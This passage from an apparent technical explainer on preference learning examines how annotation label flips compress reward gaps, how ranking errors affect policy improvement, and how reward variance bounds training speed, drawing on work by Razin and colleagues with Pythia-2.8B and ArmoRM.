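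Compression alone does not invalidate this argument, but it can make the improvement much smaller. In the example with rare excellent responses, their share still rises from 1% to 7%, but it would have reached 36% without flips. The theorem also assumes that training reaches the exact optimum.

Nishimori and colleagues assume that every pair of responses can occur and that the fit reaches the lowest possible loss. Under these assumptions, a suitable loss gives the right sign for each pair and therefore a correct ranking. With the ordinary logistic loss, flips undermine the second assumption because no set of scores can match all the compressed gaps. The fit is then the compromise that Pukdee and colleagues describe, which can still rank B above A if annotators rarely compare the three additional pairs. One-sided errors can make the ranking wrong even for a single pair.

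A policy trained on a wrong ranking can still improve on the reference policy. The three-link fit to the four responses with true rewards of 4 (A), 3.8 (B), 1.9 and 0 ranks B above A. If the reference policy produces all four equally often and β = 1, training on this fit raises the average true reward from 2.43 to 3.45, compared with 3.75 for training on the true rewards. But if the reference policy already produces almost only A and B, in equal shares, training shifts it towards B and the average falls from 3.90 to 3.87. Ranking errors among the best responses therefore matter more as the reference policy improves.

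### Reward variance and training speed

Policy training can be very slow even when the reward model ranks responses perfectly. Razin and colleagues study policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy in small steps towards responses with higher rewards. They define reward variance as the variance of the learned reward over the responses the policy produces for a prompt. This equals half the average squared reward gap between two independently drawn responses, so it measures how widely the reward model separates responses.

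Their main theorem puts a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to

(average reward variance under the initial policy)^(−1/3),

and it holds for the learned and the true reward alike. The constant depends on the KL coefficient, the maximum length of a response and the network. When the variance is low, the gradient is small. Razin and colleagues show that it also can't grow quickly during training, because the higher derivatives of the objective are small too. One consequence is that a reward model with perfect accuracy can take arbitrarily long to produce an improvement that a far less accurate one produces quickly.

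If flips shrink all reward gaps by a factor c, the reward variance falls by c² and the lower bound on training time rises by a factor of c^(−2/3). For small gaps, a flip rate of ε = 0.1 lowers the variance by 36% and raises the bound by 16%, while ε = 0.4 lowers the variance by 96% and almost triples the bound. Training may slow down by more than the bound implies. The KL penalty has no gradient at the first step, so the whole gradient shrinks by c, and at ε = 0.1 the policy initially needs 25% more time to move the same distance.

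Razin and colleagues tested the effect of reward variance by training the language model Pythia-2.8B with several reward models, using another, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They made one reward model by shrinking the gaps between ArmoRM's scores while keeping their order, which is similar to what flips do to a single pair. This model had perfect accuracy but a reward variance of 0.111, compared with 0.256 for ArmoRM. The true reward rose much more slowly with it than with a model that ranked only 66% of the policy's own responses correctly but had a variance of 0.630. After one epoch, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but raise the true reward slowly. With longer training, the true reward levelled off earlier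 under the inaccurate models and sometimes fell.

Razin and colleagues first rescaled all the reward models to a common scale, which completely undoes a uniform shrink, so the experiment does not directly test label flips. They warn that multiplying rewards does not generally fix low variance, since it also amplifies the sampling noise in the gradient. In preliminary tests, it did not change their results.

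Because flips shrink large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones, rescaling can reverse their effect on variance. Suppose a developer scales rewards so that a typical gap in a broad dataset, originally 4, equals 1. A gap of 1 between two of the policy's own responses would then become 0.25. With flips at ε = 0.1, the two gaps are 2.05 and 0.78 before rescaling, so the smaller one becomes 0.38 afterward, and the reward variance from such pairs is 2.3 times as high as without flips. If the policy's responses instead include a few that are far better than the rest, flips make those few stand out less.
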